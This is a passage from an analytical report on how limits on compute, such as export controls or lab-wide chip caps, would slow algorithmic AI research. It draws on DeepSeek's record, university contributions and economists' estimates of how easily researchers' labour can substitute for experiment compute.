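In reinforcement learning, DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Earlier methods usually trained a second model to estimate how well the first should be doing. GRPO removes the need to train and store that second model. The first model writes several answers to the same problem, and the program subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, then divides by the standard deviation. If one answer in four is right, it gets about +1.7 and the others about −0.6.

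DeepSeek has continued to develop new methods. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two further ways of compressing attention for long texts and a new design for the connections that carry information past each layer. DeepSeek also adopted Muon, the optimiser that others had developed on small models. It had borrowed heavily for V3 too, where only 5 of the 17 innovations in Barnett's catalogue were its own. Barnett thinks even that share is inflated, because developers tend to cite their colleagues.

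### What the $5.6 million left out

DeepSeek's reported cost for V3, $5.576 million, covers 2.788 million H800-hours at $2 an hour. Llama 3.1 405B took about eleven times as many hours on faster chips. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* points out that DeepSeek had said the $5.576 million excluded earlier research and ablations on network design, algorithms and data. Many readers still took the figure for the whole cost of developing V3.

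The figure is plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies standard scaling formulas to V3's size and gets 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to what DeepSeek reported. But a cap's effect on discovery depends on the research that the figure leaves out, and DeepSeek has not published what that research cost. If the final run took roughly 10 to 23 percent of R&D compute, as at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, DeepSeek's total R&D compute would have cost between $25 million and $58 million.

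DeepSeek had much less compute than its American rivals, but some of the excluded experiments were still large. It tested ideas for V3 on models with 15.7 billion and 228.7 billion weights, the larger of which is a third the size of V3. Its published experiments on latent attention alone would take 18 months on a server with eight H100s.

It also relied on unusually good engineers. According to Interconnects, only three to five other laboratories in the world had done this kind of optimisation well. Skilled labour can evidently replace some of the compute in a final training run, but it is less clear whether skilled labour can replace the experiments.

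### What Chinese laboratories say about their chips

In May 2026 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, spoke to investors, and minutes of the meeting leaked in July. DeepSeek has not confirmed that they are accurate. Zhang, in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, quotes Liang as saying in the minutes that "the biggest gap between us and the US lies in resources". According to Spider's Web's *DeepSeek miał być wart 74 mld dol. Jeden wyciek zmienił wszystko* (2026), he added that the shortage of chips limits the company's ability to experiment, lowers the quality of its models and makes it harder to keep the best staff.

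Other passages in the leaked record support the opposite view. In The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*, an unofficial translation of selected answers, Liang says that exploratory research needs mainly ideas and very few chips. He also says that DeepSeek's weakness in post-training comes mostly from a lack of high-quality labelled data, which takes time to produce however much money or hardware a company has. About half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labelling data.

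These statements are compatible if trying out an idea takes few chips and proving it in a large model takes many. DeepSeek's staff can spend about half their time on projects they choose, but only while compute is available, according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*. Liang also had reasons to stress the shortage, since he was talking to investors and a lack of chips is a more flattering explanation for being behind than a lack of talent.

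In January 2026, Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that OpenAI devotes a massive amount of compute to next-generation research, whereas at his own company "just meeting delivery demands consumes most of our resources", as quoted in Business Today's *Stretched thin* (2026). He was speaking at a Beijing summit hosted by Tsinghua University and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026).

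By Lin's account, Alibaba used its compute to serve customers first, and research got what was left. Under a cap, a company that could lose customers to competitors may well do the same, at least at first, rather than cut everything else to protect its research.

Lin put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at less than 20 percent, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. Speakers at the summit estimated that American computing infrastructure was 10 to 100 times as large as China's. But Lin also thought scarcity forces Chinese teams to improve their algorithms and infrastructure, according to Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*.

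Neither Liang nor Lin named an experiment that his laboratory had dropped for lack of chips. Liang came closest with his estimate, in OKDIARIO's *DeepSeek pone cifras a la brecha tecnológica con EEUU*, that training a model with 800 billion active weights would take about 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. DeepSeek has far fewer, which would stop it from building such a model but is not evidence that any particular discovery is out of reach.

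### What university groups have contributed

Universities usually have far fewer chips than DeepSeek, but they have produced several standard parts of today's language models. Byte-pair encoding and RMSNorm, a simpler way of keeping a network's internal numbers in a workable range, came from the University of Edinburgh. AdamW came from Freiburg, and FlashAttention came mainly from Stanford. Barnett estimates that the experiments in the four papers on these methods used 7.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in total, which eight H100s could perform in less than three days.

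The four papers date from 2015 to 2022, when most published research used less compute than it does now. Companies later tested the papers' methods at much larger scale. A university group could show that AdamW trained small networks well, but only developers with far more compute could find out that it remained a good choice for models with hundreds of billions of weights. The papers are therefore good evidence that researchers with little compute can find some important ideas, but weaker evidence that a field of only small laboratories would have recognised and combined the best of them as quickly.

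Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) observes that many of the most notable innovations came from companies with a lot of compute. Google and OpenAI developed modern transformer language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. The essay concedes that these ideas may not have needed so much compute, and the transformer clearly did not. Rich companies also hire many of the best researchers, often from universities, so they would probably make a large share of the discoveries even if compute played no part.

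### The dispute over export controls

Barnett doubts that US export controls will slow algorithmic progress in rival states, because he thinks those states already have enough hardware for current research. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, expects the opposite. He was replying to Archimedes (2025) in *Archimedes's Shortform*, a discussion on LessWrong.

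Archimedes, a pseudonymous user, suggested that the controls might speed up progress worldwide, because Chinese laboratories short of chips concentrate on efficiency and publish their methods, which American companies can then use with much more compute.

Greenblatt thought this effect was too weak to make up for the lost experiments. He argued that compute for experiments is one of the main drivers of algorithmic progress, and perhaps the most important. Companies have expanded their compute faster than their staff in recent years. New employees tend to be somewhat less able than existing ones, and research is hard to divide among many people, whereas additional chips can run more experiments at once. He guessed that well-enforced controls might cut the compute of Chinese AI companies to a third, and that this would substantially slow their algorithmic progress.

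Archimedes then accepted that the controls slow China's research and that this loss probably outweighs any benefit from a change of direction, but did not know how to measure either. Another user argued that labour might matter more than Greenblatt thought, since a Chinese company can hire more researchers for the same money. Greenblatt agreed that labour was probably somewhat more important than compute, but doubted that extra staff could work in parallel nearly as well as extra chips.

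Barnett and Greenblatt disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Barnett compares a country's hardware with what a single successful innovation requires, while Greenblatt considers how many experiments researchers can run in a year. A laboratory with a third of the compute may still be able to run any one experiment in the catalogue, but it has to try fewer ideas or test them less thoroughly. Both arguments are consistent with slower progress in which every important method can still be found.

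The controls are also a poor test of either view because Chinese companies can get around them. According to ChinaTalk, Liang told investors that DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips" and so needed Huawei's chips less than its competitors did. Chinese companies can also rent foreign chips through the cloud. DeepSeek's success is therefore partly due to the limits of enforcement, and a cap with the same gaps would not slow research much either.

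### How followers keep up

Epoch AI's essay considers three ways a laboratory with a tenth of the leaders' compute might keep up. It could find better methods faster, copy the leaders' methods, or train on the outputs of their models. The author doubts that the first gives poorer laboratories an advantage. A shortage of chips encourages them to risk unusual designs that save compute, while a company planning an enormous training run has more to lose if a new design fails. But richer companies can run more experiments and adopt whatever the others publish. If both sides use the same improvement, the tenfold gap remains.

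Copying can be quick, even when the original developer reveals little. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, won a scientific competition in late 2020. Within seven months, a small academic team that knew only the general outline of DeepMind's design had built RoseTTAFold. It scored 80.3 percent on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90.2 percent for AlphaFold 2. Epoch AI estimates that training RoseTTAFold took 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, or about five days on eight H100s. The team achieved most of AlphaFold 2's accuracy with very little compute, but it already knew that the problem was solvable and roughly what kind of network would work.

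DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 four months after OpenAI previewed o1, the first model of this kind. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total and guesses that o1 took ten times as much. DeepSeek still had to work out a training method, and it published one that others could use, but OpenAI had already shown that the approach was worth a large investment.

Copying has limits, though. A follower that learns a method on the day of a model's release may need three months to train its own, while the leader continues to improve. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, which they would be unlikely to do if they could get everything they needed from the leaders. Research on other industries suggests that a 10 percent rise in R&D by firms with similar technology raises a company's market value by 2 to 3 percent. According to the essay,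 this is not directly comparable, but benefits of that size probably could not make up for a tenfold difference in compute.

Training on a leading model's outputs probably helps more. To transfer much of R1's ability to smaller Qwen models, DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens, less than 0.03 percent of the amount it used to pre-train V3. On AIME, a mathematics contest, R1 scored 79.8 percent, the Qwen model with 32 billion weights scored 72.6 percent, and the one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 percent. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on the outputs of its Claude models. Epoch AI estimates from the alleged number of exchanges that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens.

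Epoch AI tentatively concludes that training on another model's answers can cut the compute needed for a model with broad abilities severalfold, but probably not tenfold. It also expects followers to need a good deal of reinforcement learning of their own, since a model cannot learn to reason in many settings from those answers alone.

These advantages help explain why open models, many of them Chinese, have stayed roughly the same distance behind the frontier on Epoch AI's capability index. One estimate from May 2026 put the lag at about four months. Liang estimated longer lags behind the leading American companies, of 12 to 18 months for DeepSeek (Dinheiro Vivo, *DeepSeek diz que computação é maior desvantagem da China face aos EUA*) and 6 to 18 months for China's AI industry as a whole (Li 2026, *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*). Benchmarks may make trailing models look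 closer to the frontier than they are, because models trained on another model's answers often do better on standard tests than in general use.

### If every laboratory were capped

A constant lag means that followers are improving about as fast as the leaders, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from their own research, and nobody has measured that share. If a follower's methods become ten times as efficient each year, and half of that gain on a logarithmic scale comes from the leaders, the follower would achieve only about a threefold gain each year on its own.

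A universal cap would not stop all borrowing either. Laboratories could still learn from one another and from universities, and would lose only findings that need more compute to discover or demonstrate than the cap allows. Much of what DeepSeek borrowed for V3 would still be available, because the original research took little compute. Multi-token prediction would be lost under a strict cap, since Meta's experiments on it would take one server about four years.

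The effect of a cap therefore depends on how strict it is. According to Dinheiro Vivo, Liang told investors that DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips. If that is right, and if these are comparable to H100s, DeepSeek has about 2,500 times as much hardware as an eight-chip cap would allow. At 40 percent of top speed, its chips could repeat the published experiments behind all 36 innovations in Barnett's catalogue in a little over two days. Under the eight-chip cap, the final training run for V3 would take more than 30 years.

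DeepSeek's record is thus reasonable evidence about the effects of a cap that would leave each laboratory with thousands of chips. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, so a cap at DeepSeek's level would cut its compute by a factor of about 85. Research into better methods would very probably continue. It might go faster than DeepSeek's record suggests, because researchers at the richest companies, who far outnumber DeepSeek's, would also have to concentrate on efficiency.

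The university record is more relevant to a cap of a few chips, and it suggests that such a cap would not stop discovery altogether. Small groups would still find new optimisers, better ways of handling text and faster ways of doing the same calculations. But they have rarely had to develop a new approach without a richer laboratory to show that it works in large models. DeepSeek hasn't had to do that with reasoning models either, so its four-month delay after o1 doesn't show how long the first reasoning model would have taken under a cap.

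## How much slower would research go with less compute?

Laboratories with few chips keep making discoveries, but their record doesn't show how many more they would have made with ten times the compute. Economists study such questions with a production function, a formula that relates output to its inputs. Here the inputs are experiment compute and researchers' work, and the output is algorithmic progress. How much less compute would slow progress depends on how easily researchers' work can replace it, and the only direct estimates for leading AI companies support opposite conclusions.

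### A formula for research

The estimates come from Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*. They first combine research compute K and labour L into a single quantity, research input F:

F = [γK^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

Here γ is the weight of compute, between 0 and 1, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. Economists call this a constant-elasticity function because σ stays the same however much compute or labour a laboratory has. If σ is 1, the formula becomes F = K^γ × L^(1 − γ), known as Cobb-Douglas. As σ approaches 0, the scarcer input alone determines F.

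The second step turns research input into progress:

rate of improvement in A = θ × A^φ × F^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms and θ is a constant for overall productivity. The exponent φ determines whether improvements get easier or harder to find as algorithms get better, and λ, which is at most 1, accounts for effort wasted when many people work at once.

Suppose a cap cuts a laboratory's research compute to a tenth while its staff stays the same, and compute and labour have equal weight. Both inputs equal 1 before the cap, so F is also 1. If σ is 0.5, the exponent (σ − 1)/σ is −1, and after the cap F = 1/(½ × 10 + ½ × 1) = 1/5.5, or 18 percent of its former level. The table gives the same calculation for other values of σ and for milder and harsher caps.

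| σ | Research input with half the compute | With a tenth | With a hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 73% | 46% | 35% |
| 1 | 71% | 32% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 18% | 2% |
| near 0 | 50% | 10% | 1% |

The value of σ makes a very large difference if a cap cuts research compute a hundredfold, but little difference if the cap halves it, unless σ is very low. The top row also shows that a high σ cannot hold for every possible cut. With σ at 2.58, a laboratory with no compute would still have 32 percent of its research input, even though it could not train a single model.

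If λ is below 1, progress slows proportionally less than research input falls. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls λ the "stepping-on-toes parameter", because researchers working in parallel often duplicate one another's work. When a laboratory runs fewer experiments, some of those it gives up would have added little to what it knew. If λ were 0.5, a figure chosen only for illustration, cutting research input to 10 percent would reduce the rate of progress to 32 percent, and cutting input to 46 percent would reduce the rate to 68 percent.

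### Estimating σ from wages and chip prices

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 firm-years of data, each covering one company in one year. They assumed that each company chose the cheapest mix of staff and chips for the research it wanted to do. It follows that

ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/r) + constant

where H is the number of employees, w is the wage and r is the price of compute. If wages double relative to the price of compute, compute per employee should rise by a factor of 2^σ. A company that can easily replace people with chips will make a large change, and one that needs both in fixed proportions will make none.

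Over the period, compute became far cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used much more of it per employee. Whitfill and Wu's first model gives a σ of 2.58 (standard error 0.34), so compute and labour look like strong substitutes.

Their second model replaces the amount of compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, meaning trials large enough to be informative about a company's biggest models. They define this number as

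E = x × (research compute ÷ training compute)

where x measures how well researchers can extrapolate from small trials. If a trial a thousandth the size of a full training run is good enough, x is 1,000. With E in place of K, the estimate of σ falls to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Labour would then be unable to make up for missing experiments at all.

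The two models give opposite results because the first uses the price of an operation and the second uses the price of a trial at a fixed fraction of frontier size. Suppose the cost of an operation falls to a tenth while the largest training runs grow a hundredfold. A trial at 1 percent of frontier size then costs ten times as much as before. Suppose also that wages stay the same and companies spend a growing share of their research budgets on compute. In the first model, they are shifting their spending towards an input that has become cheaper, as buyers do with substitutes. In the second, they are spending a larger share on an input that has become more expensive, because they cannot do without it.

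Whitfill and Wu see advantages in both models. The first relies on better data, but if it were correct, accounting for training compute should not have changed the estimate, and doing so changed it completely. They leaned towards the second model when they first presented the work, though both could be wrong.

The weakest data are for research compute. Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI had spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and every year. The resulting figures are far too low. They imply that OpenAI's research compute for 2023 and 2024 cost about $30 million, but the company reportedly booked $1 billion for 2024 alone. If the figures were off by the same proportion every year, the estimate of σ would not be affected, but it would be if the proportion changed along with prices.

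The assumption is a bigger problem in the second model, where the number of near-frontier experiments depends on the ratio of research to training compute. If that ratio is always a third, the number of experiments never changes for any company, and Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the equation they fitted, which helps explain why the model accounts for 98 percent of the variation in the data.

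Cunningham and colleagues report, using Whitfill and Wu's data, that staff numbers at OpenAI and Anthropic grew two- to threefold a year between 2022 and 2024. This hiring would have been pointless if the number of experiments had stayed constant and labour could not replace them. Either the number of experiments grew too, or labour was more useful than the estimate implies.

The first model's result is also less certain than its standard error suggests. σ falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu adjust the price of compute. Whitfill's reason for such an adjustment, given in a forum discussion, is that better algorithms let a laboratory do more with each chip, so the effective price of compute has fallen faster than rental prices. He assumed that better algorithms halve the compute needed every eight months. The adjustment makes the companies' response look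 weaker because they were responding to a larger fall in price.

The paper describes this result as qualitatively similar to the main one, but σ falls from well above 1 to slightly below it, with a standard error of 0.10. A σ of 0.89 would leave a laboratory with 29 percent of its research input after a tenfold cut in compute, instead of 46 percent. The second model's estimate stayed close to zero or below it in every check.

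Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. The unresolved question they identify is whether research needs more compute as the models it is meant to improve get larger.

### If experiments and training runs shrink together

In the second model, the number of near-frontier experiments depends only on the ratio of research compute to training compute. A cap that shrinks research compute and the largest training runs by the same factor leaves that ratio unchanged, so the laboratory can run as many near-frontier experiments as before. If it also keeps its staff, its research input does not fall. Whitfill and Wu do not draw this conclusion about caps, which is an inference from their formula.

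Suppose a laboratory has 50 units of research compute and its largest training run uses 10. If a cap reduces these to 5 and 1, the ratio of research compute to the largest run stays at 5. If the laboratory keeps the run at 10 and cuts research compute to 5, the ratio falls to 0.5 and, with σ near zero, research input falls to a tenth. The same estimate of σ can imply a tenfold slowdown or none, depending on whether the laboratory also shrinks its largest run.

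The inference is most plausible for work that fits known methods to a particular model, such as choosing a data mixture or a learning rate. These trials only have to be informative about that model, so they can be smaller if the final model is smaller. The inference is less plausible for methods whose gains grow with scale, because moving all research to a smaller scale might make the same number of experiments less productive. Some experiments, such as those on reinforcement learning, also have a minimum useful size.

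Whitfill and Wu assume that the ratio was the same every year, so their data cannot be used to test the inference. The inference still shows why an estimate of how strongly compute limits research is not enough to predict what a cap would do.

### What researchers expect

Ryan Greenblatt, who expects US export controls to slow Chinese research, has also put a number on the general effect. If the number and quality of human researchers stayed the same and they had a fifth of the compute, he would expect algorithmic progress to go about half as fast. He assumes a Cobb-Douglas formula in which

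rate of progress ∝ (speed of labour)^0.5 × (compute)^0.5

so a fivefold cut slows progress by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. By the same formula, a tenfold cut would slow it about 3.2 times. The cut to a third that he thought export controls might impose on Chinese companies would slow their research about 1.7 times. He would expect a fivefold cut to slow research about 3.5 times if AI systems did all of it, since the researchers themselves would then need compute.

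In the discussion that Archimedes started, Greenblatt also guessed that AI companies would be roughly indifferent between having twice the compute and having staff who work 1.6 times as fast, though he thought 1.35 was plausible too. If the two exponents add up to 1, as in his formula, these guesses imply an exponent for compute of about 0.4 or 0.3. A fivefold cut in compute would then slow progress by a factor of 1.9 or 1.6. His judgements are fairly consistent with one another, but they describe small changes from present conditions, and he did not offer them as a guide to hundredfold cuts.

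Some of the other evidence comes from surveys of AI researchers about hypothetical changes to their working conditions. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), part of the work behind the scenario *AI 2027*, relied partly on these surveys. Greenblatt calculated that the survey numbers imply an exponent for compute of about 0.43, so a fivefold cut in compute would slow progress by a factor of about 2.

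Kokotajlo and Lifland also describe how a leading company might divide its compute in a typical month. Most of it goes to one large training run, and many teams share the rest. Each team does about one small training run a week and uses even smaller runs to find bugs. While one team writes code, its share of the chips works on another team's experiments. In such a company, researchers already compete for chips, and a cut in research compute would quickly mean fewer or smaller runs. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that even if coding became a hundred times faster, research would speed up only about fivefold, largely because researchers would still have to wait for experiments and decide what to try next. They say this forecast relied substantially on intuition, and they replaced it with a new model in December 2025.

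Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* reports similar views from earlier interviews with five AI researchers. They thought compute for experiments would probably be a bottleneck even with abundant labour, but that more labour could get significantly more out of the same compute through better experimental design, better choice of projects and smaller experiments. Their estimates of how much abundant AI labour might speed up progress ranged from 2 to 20 times.

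Company budgets provide another estimate. If a company spends its research budget well, the last dollar spent on chips should be worth as much as the last dollar spent on salaries. Under that assumption, the exponent on compute equals compute's share of the budget. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) puts this share at 59 to 75 percent for OpenAI and uses a central value of about two thirds, which means that 1 percent more compute would raise research input by about two thirds of a percent. This is higher than the exponents from surveys and personal judgement, but it applies to research input, and a λ below 1 would reduce the effect on progress.

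The assumption that companies spend well may be wrong. A reader of Whitfill and Wu's work guessed that Anthropic's research output would rise by a factor of 1.5 if it doubled its researchers but only 1.18 if it doubled its chips, even though it spends more on chips than on researchers. The 1.18 figure corresponds to an exponent of 0.24. The table shows what each exponent implies if it holds over the whole range.

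| Basis | Exponent for compute | Slowdown with a fifth of the compute | With a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader's guess about Anthropic | 0.24 | 1.5 times | 1.7 times |
| Survey behind *AI 2027*, as Greenblatt reads it | 0.43 | 2.0 times | 2.7 times |
| Greenblatt's own formula | 0.5 | 2.2 times | 3.2 times |
| OpenAI's spending (Ho and Whitfill), with λ = 1 | 0.67 | 2.9 times | 4.7 times |

All four rows give a slowdown much smaller than the cut in compute. That pattern follows from using a Cobb-Douglas formula with an exponent below 1, so the rows aren't independent evidence for it. If labour and compute are strong complements, the later parts of a large cut slow research more than the early ones, and an exponent based on present conditions will underestimate the total slowdown.

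A cap might also freeze compute instead of cutting it. Ho and Whitfill put OpenAI's growth at about 3.7-fold a year for compute and 2.3-fold for staff, and take algorithmic progress to be about threefold a year. With a weight of two thirds for compute, these rates imply that if compute stopped growing and staff kept growing as before, progress would eventually slow to about 1.3-fold a year. This is a rough inference from a simple model, and staff could not double every year for long, but it suggests that freezing compute could in time slow research as much as a large one-off cut.

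### Can labour replace compute more easily than in other industries?

Before anyone had estimated σ for AI companies, the debate relied on estimates from other industries. Epoch AI pointed to a study of American manufacturing that put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at about 0.7, and suggested that AI research might be similar. Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that such estimates are a poor guide and that labour can probably replace compute more easily in AI research. The dispute was about whether automated researchers could speed up progress without more chips. It bears on caps because cutting compute to a tenth raises the ratio of labour to compute tenfold, just as hiring ten times the staff would.

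Davidson's main objection is that the economic estimates have implausible implications. If σ is below 1 and compute is fixed, progress has a maximum speed, however much labour is added. With equal weights and a σ of about 0.7, that maximum is six times the present speed. Davidson thinks a maximum below ten times is implausible, and one below 30 times somewhat implausible, because brilliant and tireless researchers could design much better experiments, stop failing ones early and make every part of the software more efficient. He concludes that σ is most likely between about 0.83 and 1, but admits that a sceptic could accept a low maximum speed.

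The choice between these values of σ matters much less for a cap than for the original debate. With a tenth of the compute, research input falls to 24 percent of its original level if σ is 0.7, 28 percent if it is 0.83 and 32 percent if it is 1. With a hundredth, it falls to 4, 6 and 10 percent, which are all severe reductions. Someone who agrees with Davidson should still expect a strict cap to slow research greatly, unless λ is very low.

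Some of Davidson's other reasons apply directly to caps. He notes that economists find higher values of σ over longer periods, and cites the economist Charles Jones's suggestion that firms need time to invent methods suited to a new mix of inputs. Under a cap, laboratories would at first keep habits formed when chips were plentiful and would later learn to plan experiments more carefully, so the slowdown would be worst in the early years. Davidson expected very fast AI researchers to adjust within days or weeks, but human laboratories would need much longer.

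He also argues that researchers can improve AI in several ways and will choose whichever suits the inputs they have. They might work on better data or on scaffolding, the software that helps a finished model use tools and divide a task into steps. The cost records of Olmo 3 partly counter this, because choosing data mixtures took a good deal of that project's compute. Scaffolding needs no new training, but its gains depend on the model it is built around.

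Davidson also argues that researchers need compute only to run experiments, and that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If that requirement halves, a laboratory with a fixed number of chips can run twice as many experiments at the same level of capability. Part of a cap's effect would therefore wear off as algorithms improved. The obvious reply is that only experiments close to the size of the largest models are really informative, and better algorithms don't increase the number of those, because companies use the compute they save to build stronger models.

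Davidson answers that researchers may be able to extrapolate from ever smaller trials. He adds that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments has fallen over the past decade without any slowdown in progress. One reader objected that this might not be true within a single company. A laboratory that now spends $100 million on a model, instead of $1 million, can still spend another $50 million on 500 trials, each a thousandth of the model's size. Davidson thought companies had increased the size of their training runs faster than their total compute, but he was not confident. Neither side can settle the point without figures from the companies.

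History is also evidence against the simple formula with a low σ. Compute for AI experiments has grown by a factor of about 100 million in 13 years, while the number of people working on frontier AI has grown by a factor of perhaps 1,000 to 10,000. Companies have spent a growing share of their budgets on chips. If compute and labour were strong complements, that share should have shrunk, because labour would have become so scarce relative to compute that more chips were almost worthless. Davidson accepted this as evidence against a σ below about 0.83. He found it weaker evidence against the version that counts near-frontier experiments, because their number has changed much less.

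In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland make a related argument about an imaginary company. It can use the same total compute as a real laboratory but has fewer researchers and much less time, so each researcher has about 625,000 H100s. Most people would expect it to make far less progress than the real laboratory. By the same reasoning, a laboratory with much more and faster labour than today's should make far more. Someone who thinks compute is the bottleneck could reply that the imaginary company lacks people to write the experiments, while real researchers constantly ask for more chips, so the benefit of extra labour could level off near today's ratio of labour to compute.

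A cap would move laboratories towards less compute per researcher, the opposite direction from the imaginary company. The researchers' requests for more chips are therefore more relevant evidence, since they suggest that a lack of compute is already limiting some of their work.

Davidson's argument about talent helps least in predicting the effect of a cap. Economic studies measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them cleverer or faster, which he thinks is much larger. He cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee. But a cap would not make researchers any better. One company might use the money it saved on chips to hire stronger staff, but companies could not all do so at once, because the number of excellent researchers would stay the same.

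### How to find out

The best test would deliberately vary compute and labour. Cunningham and colleagues propose that AI companies give teams randomised amounts of research labour and experiment compute, then compare how much progress the teams make. Random assignment would address a basic weakness of the historical data, in which compute, wages, staff and model size all changed together. Ho and Whitfill suggest a similar trial with compute budgets, and experiments to test how well methods found in small training runs work in large ones. Whitfill and Wu also plan randomised trials.

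Such trials are expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest two cheaper alternatives. One is to use AI labour instead of human labour. The other is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, and twice both. Researchers and compute are substitutes if the product of the first two answers is larger than the third, and complements if it is smaller.

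Changes in compute by a factor of two are probably too small for a survey to give a clear result. With equal weights and λ equal to 1, doubling compute alone raises research input by a factor of 1.33 if σ is 0.5 and 1.47 if σ is 2.58, a difference no manager could reliably detect. A tenfold cut separates the two cases much better, leaving 18 percent of the original input if σ is 0.5 and 46 percent if σ is 2.58. A trial meant to predict the effect of a strict cap should therefore give some teams a tenth of their usual compute or less.

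The organisers would need some compute outside the teams' budgets to measure the gain from each new method on larger models. They would also have to run the trial long enough for teams to adapt how they work, since results from a few weeks would mostly reflect the initial disruption. Teams with little compute should not see what the better-equipped teams discover, or they would benefit from experiments that nobody could run under a universal cap.

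To choose between Whitfill and Wu's two models, the organisers would also have to vary the size of the AI model that each team is trying to improve. If a team with a tenth of the compute does as well as the others when its target model is also a tenth of the size, then progress depends on the number of near-frontier experiments a team can run, and a cap that shrinks compute and model size together would do little to slow research at the new scale. If the team does much worse, the absolute amount of compute matters. Small laboratories could run a version of this test. Only a few companies could repeat it near the frontier because, as Ho and Whitfill point out, checking a method at that scale takes a frontier training run.

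## Will algorithmic research come to depend more or less on experiments?

All estimates of how much a lack of compute slows research are based on past conditions, which may change over the many years a cap could last. The remaining ideas may become harder to test, while researchers may learn to get more out of each experiment. It is hard to say which effect will be larger. But if AI systems take over much of the research, total compute will almost certainly matter more to it, because those systems run on the same chips as the experiments.

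### Why discoveries may need larger experiments

Researchers can find each idea only once. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI writes that the field has already used up some easy gains, such as removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and data. His central estimate is that doubling the total research effort to date makes AI systems about 2.1 times as efficient. At that rate, if yearly effort stopped growing, each further doubling of efficiency would take about twice as long as the one before.

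Some kinds of improvement that take very little compute to test are also limited in how far they can go. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. A kernel that is 50 percent efficient can become at most twice as efficient. As these gains run out, more of the remaining progress will have to come from ideas that need real training runs. Barnett's finding that the compute behind a typical innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year is consistent with this, though laboratories may have used more compute simply because they had more.

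Other ideas matter only in large models. Patel and Han's September 2026 essay *Pretraining progress is mostly data* observes that much research on model design has served to keep bigger training runs from failing. As models and clusters grow, the signals that guide training can explode or vanish, and memory and bandwidth can run out. A researcher who trains only small models may never encounter these problems and so may be unable to tell whether a fix works. But if a cap limited the size of every training run, nobody would need fixes for larger ones.

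Reinforcement learning research is likely to need more compute as developers train models on longer tasks. According to METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, the length of task that the best models complete half the time has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. The compute for a trial depends on how many attempts the model makes and how long each one is. A trial of 100,000 attempts requires the model to write a billion tokens if each attempt is 10,000 tokens long, and 100 billion if each is a million. More chips can run more attempts at once, but they do little to speed up each one.

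### Getting more from each trial

However, researchers could reduce the compute they need by planning their experiments better. Suppose a laboratory has 100 ideas, and a full trial of each takes one unit of compute. If it can drop 80 of them after a tenth of the trial, the total falls from 100 units to 28. If trials a third of the size are also just as informative, the total falls to about 9, so better planning could make up for a tenfold cut in compute.

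Real savings would probably be smaller, because early results can mislead. The ranking of two optimisers can reverse late in training, and a reinforcement learning method that starts slowly may eventually perform better. In Forethought's paper on compute bottlenecks, Davidson describes a further objection from sceptics, that researchers cannot repeat the saving once their experiments are as efficient as possible, while ideas keep getting harder to find. Better planning may therefore delay a slowdown for some years without preventing it.

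A laboratory will normally use better algorithms to build a stronger model, so they do not by themselves let it run more near-frontier experiments. It can run more only if smaller experiments become informative or if it uses the better algorithms to shrink its final training run.

General efficiency gains reduce the compute needed to study behaviour that appears at a fixed level of ability. Suppose a reinforcement learning method works only on models that now take 10²³ FLOP to train, or about a year on a server with eight H100s running at 40 percent of top speed. If compute needs fell threefold a year, the same server could train an equally capable model in about 40 days two years later. Small laboratories could gradually study behaviour that only the largest models show today, but they still couldn't study the newest behaviour of the largest models unless the cap had stopped those models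 from advancing.

### If most progress comes from data

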